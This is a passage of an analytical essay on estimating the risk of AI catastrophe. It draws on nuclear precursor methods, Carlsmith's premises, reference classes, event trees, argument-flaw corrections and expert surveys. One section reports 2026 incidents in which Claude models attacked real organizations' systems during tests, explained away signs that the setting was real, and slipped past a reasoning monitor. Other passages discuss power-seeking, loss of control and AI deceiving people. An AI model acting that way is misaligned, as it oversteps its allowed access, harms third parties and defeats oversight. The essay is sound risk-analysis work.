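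The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program does this for individual events. Analysts take each incident as given and estimate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. Wheatley and colleagues explain how to combine the results:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of these conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years of operation.

For example, suppose there are three incidents in 1,000 reactor-years, none of which damages a core, and their conditional probabilities of core damage are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. These add up to 0.111, or about 1 in 9,000 per reactor-year. Using real American precursors, Wheatley and colleagues found that the frequency was high before Three Mile Island and fell by about two orders of magnitude after it, which they attribute to the reforms that followed.

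The conditional probabilities still come from models of how accidents unfold, and the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Scoring every actual accident as inevitable also makes the total too high, as Wheatley and colleagues point out. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, even though the valve that stuck open that day might have closed.

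### The 2026 AI incidents as precursors

AI developers now have their own incidents to classify. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's fuller account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case.

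In all four cases, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, and they attacked real systems while trying. One stopped when it realized its surroundings were real. Anthropic judged that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other systems or tried to hide what they had done.

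These cases are good candidates for precursors of a damaging cyberattack by an AI system that nobody ordered to attack real targets. A reactor analyst would next ask whether the remaining safeguards would have held, and Anthropic partly did this. The models had been running without the protections that come with released versions. When the company tested those protections on the three cases it studied in depth, one set would have blocked all three attacks and another would have blocked two. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious case because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

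Anthropic also recreated the most serious case in a simulation. The model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These percentages are closer to a conditional probability than anything in the record of safe years. But Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world because the recreated setting really was a simulation.

It is much harder to call the incidents precursors of human extinction. For a reactor, engineers can list the barriers between a stuck valve and a release of radiation, and estimate how often each fails. Nobody has an agreed list of what else would have to go wrong for a reckless intrusion during a test to lead to everyone's death. Without one, the probability of extinction given such an incident could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and adding up four such numbers would not produce a useful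 estimate. The incidents are evidence against any model in which current safety testing reliably finds dangerous behavior before release, because Anthropic says its testing did not anticipate them.

The first account was incomplete, as it was at Three Mile Island. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 test transcripts missed a set that also had internet access, and the fourth case, from January, was not found until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also withdrew its July statement that the incidents were closer to operational failures, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. A count of AI precursors made in June 2026 would have left out all four cases.

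Nobody had agreed beforehand what such incidents would mean, either. A pessimist can cite the attacks as evidence that developers do not control their systems, while an optimist can point to the attacks' narrow scope and the lower rates in newer models. Before the next case, the two could still agree, for instance, that an intrusion with all the standard safeguards running should raise both their estimates, and that several years of thorough searches that find none should lower them.

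## Building a probability from scenarios and correcting for model error

Agreeing on tests in advance helps only once the evidence arrives, and people making decisions about AI need a probability before then. An analyst can estimate one by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps, using the rate of similar events, or listing possible accidents and adding up their probabilities. Her reasoning may contain a mistake whichever method she uses, and when the estimate is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate.

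### A chain of conditional steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it can no longer control. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed.

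Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
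| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third premise only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and companies would face lawsuits, regulation and public anger for releasing a dangerous system. He doubted the fourth because smaller failures might give people enough warning, the systems might be too limited to do so much damage, and those in charge would have strong reasons to prevent it. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

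The resulting probability includes catastrophes in which people lose control of their future but survive, so an analyst who wants expected deaths would have to add a seventh step for the share of all these catastrophes that kill everyone.

Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. His low-end figures for every premise gave about 1%, his high-end figures gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without changing the figures for the separate premises.

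A chain like this lets readers adjust individual estimates and see how the final probability changes. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, would get 9.9%.

### Whether long chains give low answers

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid mathematics, but people may choose the inputs badly. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith lists three ways it could distort his result.

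People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the final estimate. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can get at most 53% from six premises, 28% from twelve and 12% from twenty, whatever the subject.

They may also fail to imagine how much the earlier premises, if true, would change their view of the later ones. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has an 80% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. At the outset each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, so a careless analyst multiplies the three 50% chances together and gets 12.5%. But if the first safeguard fails, control is probably hard, which raises the second safeguard's chance of failing to 68%. If that fails too, the third has a 76% chance. The correct probability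 that all three fail is 26%, about twice the careless estimate.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post announcing his report, he wrote that he did not think they made up more than about half of the risk, which would allow a total of up to 10%.

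Carlsmith replies to the general objection by arguing that a short argument has its own bias, because it can hide how many separate things must happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This check is weak because he already knew his first answer and was trying to keep the two versions consistent.

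Other people's numbers are more informative. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%. Nate Soares, who thinks catastrophe is very likely, used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He chose 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy, but he attributed most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% to disagreement about AI itself. He seems right, since Carlsmith used the same three premises and still got 5%.

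In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks Carlsmith's framing may lead people to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Lifland would ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state requires four achievements, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity has only a 41% chance of getting there.

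Lifland's framing can distort the estimate in the opposite direction, because the same reluctance to go above 80% now makes the danger look larger. An experienced forecaster similarly wrote in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft that breaking a question into steps often improves forecasts, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, but that a list of several plausible-sounding routes to disaster can also mislead people. An analyst can guard against both errors by working the problem in each direction and looking for the reason if the answers disagree.

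### Borrowing a rate from other events

A reference class is a set of past cases an analyst considers similar enough to supply a starting probability. No class obviously contains the arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, so Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several and calculated the probability each would imply. These are his figures for human extinction over fifty years. The averages give more weight to the comparisons he found more plausible.

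| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Extinctions per invention | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2 in 10 billion | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
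| Other proposed extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons and so on | 0 | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The average for new species is more than a thousand times the average for other extinction threats. Choices within a class matter almost as much, because the same extinctions can yield very different estimates. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. If superhuman AI is to people as people were to mammoths, that suggests a 50% chance of extinction. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25%. Humans are also one of about 450 species of primate, and dividing by 450 instead gives 0.11%.

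No earlier invention has caused an extinction, so probabilities estimated from that record depend largely on a starting assumption, as they do with Laplace's rule of succession. The assumption Freitas-Groff used gives a probability of 0.5 / (n + 1) after n threatening inventions without an extinction, which is 6.3% for seven inventions and 0.6% for 81. An analyst who counts all nuclear devices as one invention will therefore estimate a higher risk from the same history than one who counts each kind separately.

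Across several ways of combining the classes, Freitas-Groff found starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. Their ordinary average is 3.75%. Their geometric average, which gives very low figures much more influence, is 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric average is 0.1%. Both methods are standard, but switching from the ordinary to the geometric average lowers expected deaths from about 308 million to about 2.6 million.

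Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing whichever reference class supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Anyone who starts above 10%, for example, is probably thinking about what humans did to other animals. He offers his figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for whatever is special about AI.

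He also estimated what share of the resources now available to people would come under AI control, using comparisons such as the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. The averages were between 16% and 26%, far above those for extinction. This gap supports keeping Carlsmith's question about lost power separate from the question of how many people would die.

### Adding up accident scenarios

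In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate each sequence's probability from the probabilities of the events in it, and add up the results. They draw the sequences as trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as a melted core, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works.

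In an invented event tree for AI, criminals try to shut down a large power grid 20 times a year. They get into the control system in 10% of attempts, stay undetected in 20% of those break-ins, and cause a month-long blackout in 5% of the undetected ones. The expected frequency is 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year, or one blackout every 50 years. If a new AI model doubles the number of attempts, the chance of getting in and the chance of staying undetected, the frequency rises eightfold, to one blackout about every six years. The analyst would then draw trees for other attacks and add the frequencies.

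*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk modeling needs both a causal story and numbers, and that most published work on AI has only one. Developers often report how well a model scores on a hacking test, but that score is only one input to an estimate of harm, which also depends on who attacks, how often, and how well the targets defend themselves.

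Researchers have begun to build fuller models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues that starts from historical data on cyberattacks. Experts then estimate how far an AI model with a given test score would change each step of an attack, and a computer draws thousands of random values from their estimates to produce a range of yearly damage. Another method, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, takes assessors through a structured list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge, access to tools and areas of impact. It places risks in broad bands because there is too little failure data for exact probabilities.

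Jackson and Raman's paper followed a workshop with 22 experts, and it is frank about how far these methods are from what nuclear engineers have. A reactor has a known set of pumps and valves, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues name several further gaps:

- Most models assume that their inputs are independent, with little justification. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related, and there is rarely enough data to estimate those relationships.
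- Most models describe one moment. Real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours.
- The scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong, so the totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government choose between precautions, but it cannot show that a system is safe.
- Nobody can check the results against actual catastrophes, because none have happened.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can make a risk estimate far too low. If three safeguards each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single trick defeats all three one time in 1,000, the true probability is about a thousand times higher.

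Workshop participants doubted that existing data could support very elaborate models, whose results look precise but might change completely if one guess changed slightly. Some researchers fill gaps in expert knowledge by using language models to simulate experts, but the assessment then depends partly on the systems being assessed. Jackson and colleagues favor building several simple models with different assumptions. Even if these models give different estimates of the total damage, the same precaution might reduce it most in all of them.

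### Stories for insurers to price

A list of scenarios can contain only the ones somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list, based on an exercise that insurers carry out under US terrorism insurance law. One year's instructions described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta that scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, with the wind blowing toward the northeast at five to ten miles an hour. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers had to estimate what it would cost them in damaged property, lost business and medical care.

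For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist who uses an AI system to make a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway. Underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would estimate the story's probability and losses. The agency would combine their estimates with those for disasters that have occurred, publish the total, and then write another story.

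Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that God alone knows. Each round moves one from the last group into the second. If an imagined disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, its expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An analyst who studies only history may still notice some share π of that risk, so her error is

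(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

Suppose a disaster costing $500 billion has a yearly frequency of 0.01, and an analyst identifies only a fifth of the risk. Her estimate of the expected annual loss is then $4 billion too low.

The formula can only give a negative error or none, because it uses the underwriters' estimates as the standard. The paper allows for random mistakes in their loss estimates but assumes that these mistakes average out to zero. It also considers underwriters who become too anxious and exaggerate, which could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology. One protection is to separate the people who write the stories from those who price them.

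Another difficulty with pricing a detailed scenario is that its probability is practically zero, as it is for a bomb at one street corner on one particular morning. A government needs the probability of all similar attacks, and someone has to decide how similar they must be. The Atlanta exercise mostly avoided this problem by asking about losses, which insurers estimate well because they know what buildings and hospital stays cost. For human extinction, however, the probability is much harder to estimate than the loss, so the proposal seems better suited to AI disasters small enough for insurers to stay in business.

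### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Suppose a careful report concludes that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

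The first product covers the case in which the report is right, and the second covers the case in which it contains a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the report had been flawed.

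To find out how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at several kinds of error. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

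A probability estimate may be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the model or the theory behind it may be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside but was then unknown. Ord and colleagues therefore split the probability that an argument is sound into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model given that theory, and correct calculations. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

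These error rates are good evidence that P(not A) is rarely as low as one in a million. They are much weaker evidence about P(X|not A), because most mistakes do not turn a safe activity into a deadly one. If P(X|not A) were one in a million in the example above, instead of one in a thousand, the corrected risk would be only two in a billion.

### The particle collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collider would create a lump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched. A safety analysis for the American collider RHIC put the chance of this below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is 1.5 million times the limit it reported.

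They also argue that RHIC's safety case did contain a flaw. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case ignored the anthropic shadow. Thomas's argument about survival casts doubt on whether this was a flaw. Even after correcting for it, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the safety case may have reached the right conclusion even if its argument was faulty.

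For the larger collider at CERN, the main worry was a black hole. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

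They did praise the CERN analysis for using several arguments. The first was that black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, known physics implied that they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If both claims were wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that such black holes either could not form or would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the others fail, so the chance that all of them are wrong is much smaller than the chance that one is.

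Some critics feared that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answered that the world is just as likely to end because someone did not drop the pencil, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied the method to their own paper and concluded that, even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, a reported risk of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

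### Claims that extinction is impossible or nearly certain

Uncertainty about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk. The corrected figure is a weighted average of the reported probability and the probability if the argument fails, so it lies between them. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and extinction would have a 5% chance if it were. The correction would then raise a reported probability below 5% and lower one above 5%.

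| Reported probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% |
| 99% | 89.6% |

Suppose someone argues that AI cannot cause extinction because people can always switch it off. If the argument is sound, the risk is zero. But if there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, the overall risk is 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, which is 41 million expected deaths. To put the risk below one in a million, they would have to believe the argument had less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of being wrong. Few arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much confidence.

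Now take someone who argues that superhuman AI is 99% certain to kill everyone. The same correction gives

(0.99 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 89.6%.

The risk is still very high, but humanity's chance of survival has risen from 1% to 10.4%. He might object that even if his argument for doom failed, extinction would still be as likely as not. The corrected probability of extinction would then be about 94%, and the chance of survival would be about six times what he claimed.

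The correction matters much less for estimates in the middle of the range. Under the table's assumptions, Carlsmith's original estimate stays at about 5% and Soares's falls from 77% to about 70%.

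## Probabilities stated by AI experts and the dispute over their use

Carlsmith and Soares showed the steps behind their estimates. Most of the probabilities that politicians and journalists quote have no such steps behind them and are just numbers that AI experts gave when asked. The answers range from almost zero to almost certain, partly because the experts disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

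### What the surveys asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Randomly chosen groups received different wordings of the question about extinction. Those given the most general wording estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

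AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that at least 95% of respondents answered such questions, in reply to the charge that only a handful of people had. A harder objection is that researchers who agree to take such a survey may worry about AI more, or less, than those who ignore the invitation.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety let the organisers share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. As the organisers acknowledged, the sample probably leans towards high estimates, because people who consider the danger small rarely work on preventing it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a higher median, between 40% and 60%, among attendees surveyed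 before a public event at Harvard.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate results for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

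| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
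| Harvard audience | As in the first row, with "unimpeded" added | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% | – |

### How the wording changes the answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the estimates in the table's third row, which covers only that cause, should not be higher than those in the first, which covers all causes. Yet the researchers who considered only loss of control gave a median twice as high. Part of the difference may arise because people favor round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the mean was higher too, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap in groups of this size. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster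 easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues found that wording had even larger effects on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though the two milestones are nearly the same, since an occupation is a collection of tasks.

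Combining extinction with disempowerment causes a different problem. One respondent in the February 2026 survey put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few human values survive. If someone gives the median answer of 25% and thinks a quarter of these futures end in extinction, her probability of extinction is about 6%, which means 510 million expected deaths. A reader who takes the whole 25% to be extinction would calculate two billion.

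Conditional questions show more clearly where people disagree. The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The figures were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100. To get a single probability, a reader has to supply the chance of each kind of progress. Using the 2100 figures, someone who considers the two scenarios equally likely gets 6%, while someone who gives rapid progress a one-in-ten chance gets 2.8%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be and still state different risks, because one of them doesn't expect it soon.

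Expectations about dates vary a great deal. The safety leaders' median date for AI able to automate over 90% of today's jobs was 2033. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reporting on the panel's previous wave in April and May, gives a median of 2050 for the year when most panelists will agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if that happens this century. The definitions differ, but hardly by enough to explain the 17-year gap. Among the safety leaders, those who expected that level of automation sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

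Experts can assign a substantial probability to catastrophe and still be optimistic about AI. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the panel's April and May wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

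### Why the mean can be three times the median

The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't reflect how extreme the others are, whereas the mean depends on the size of every answer. Five researchers who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the actual group of 1,321. The 65% answer contributes 13 of those 16.2 points. Raising it to 99% would increase the mean to 23% and leave the median at 5%. Lowering the 0.1% answer to one in a billion would not noticeably change either.

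The real answers varied about as widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed them and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

If every answer referred to extinction, the median would give 410 million expected deaths and the mean 1.3 billion. An analyst who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected loss is an average over all the possibilities, including those she finds hard to believe. But a few careless or exaggerated answers can inflate the mean, and the median is less sensitive to them. The geometric average that Freitas-Groff also tried would give 3.2% for the five researchers. A report that says "experts put the risk at 5%" without saying that this is the median omits a mean about three times as high.

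### The case that no figure is justified

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. For car accidents, choosing a different class might change an insurer's estimate by about 20%. For political events, a suitable class is harder to choose but can still help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, but they think finding a suitable class is far harder for extinction caused by AI than even for the collapse of the Soviet Union. Past extinctions of species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents do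 not show whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Freitas-Groff obtained a wide range of starting probabilities from such classes, which supports their argument.

A forecaster who has no similar cases to count might still deduce a probability from a theory. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any on record. They have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an impact's energy to its frequency and to the amount of dust it would throw up. For AI, the unknowns are future inventions and how governments and companies will respond, and no accepted theory covers either. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation,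 and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill in one field may not carry over to another. A superb record on elections, for example, would be no reason to believe a forecast that aliens will land within a year. They also argue that ordinary scoring can't detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the truth. The second does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

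The two forecasters' answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and on those the penalty for saying 1% is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts are needed for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. They find it takes around a hundred million with the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

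The totals are so large partly because the two forecasters in this example answer different questions, which adds luck to the difference between their scores. If they answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. That is still more than anyone will ever answer, so the argument holds, but the claim that such errors are undetectable is too strong, because a test could use only questions about rare events. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and her figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened, so that result would suggest her figures were too high. The test would measure her skill at predicting those events, however, and the sceptic could again ask what they have in common with AI.

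Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. Scoring can also encourage exaggeration, because the logarithmic rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster with only a vague range in mind is safer reporting its upper end. Published medians also anchor later answers, so estimates could converge without new evidence.

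Kauk's results show what such convergence might look like. He put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The newer models' answers were even closer together. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models were probably trained on the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts. Their agreement may therefore be little more than repetition of a single opinion.

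Estimates can also be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this in a note but set it aside, because they think people who use high estimates to justify restricting AI carry the burden of proof. That rule may be fair in a political debate, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants the most accurate figure. The 2023 researchers' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, less than three years later. Predicting when a mathematical problem will be solved is different from estimating the probability of extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people can show skill at forecasting milestones, and the experts expected this one much too late.

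Their deepest objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and "some experts guessed 10%" is not such a reason, even if the guess happens to be correct. A company barred from releasing an AI model for anyone to download, for example, would suffer real harm because of a danger that reasonable people dispute.

### The quarrel over "more than 10%"

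The dispute reached a far larger audience on September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

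Hubinger's statement is clearer than most because it names the outcome and the deadline and makes plain that the number is his own, but "more than 10%" has no upper limit, and he did not show how he arrived at it. Taken literally, the statement implies at least 820 million expected deaths over ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he added that the risk from current systems was low. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what they intend.

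Even this clear statement changed as people repeated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted it correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, which would more than double the yearly risk. Her main complaint was that the figure looked like a statistic but was only "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that averaging many people's hunches produces another baseless number, while attention drifts from the harm AI is already doing through fraud, blackmail and accidents.

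The computer engineer Bryan Cantrill accused the two researchers of spreading fear. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), he argued that the public has to trust experts on matters it can't check, so experts who raise an alarm should hold themselves to the highest standard of evidence. He added that frightened experts frighten other experts, and the number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence. He also gave a reason to think the risk is low: engineering requires physical work that robots cannot yet do, and AI systems have only the physical powers that people give them.

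Cantrill's point about robots is a good reason to doubt a short deadline. His point about permission is weaker, because the Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents attacked outside systems through an accidental internet connection, though not physically. An AI system might also get people to do its physical work by paying or deceiving them.

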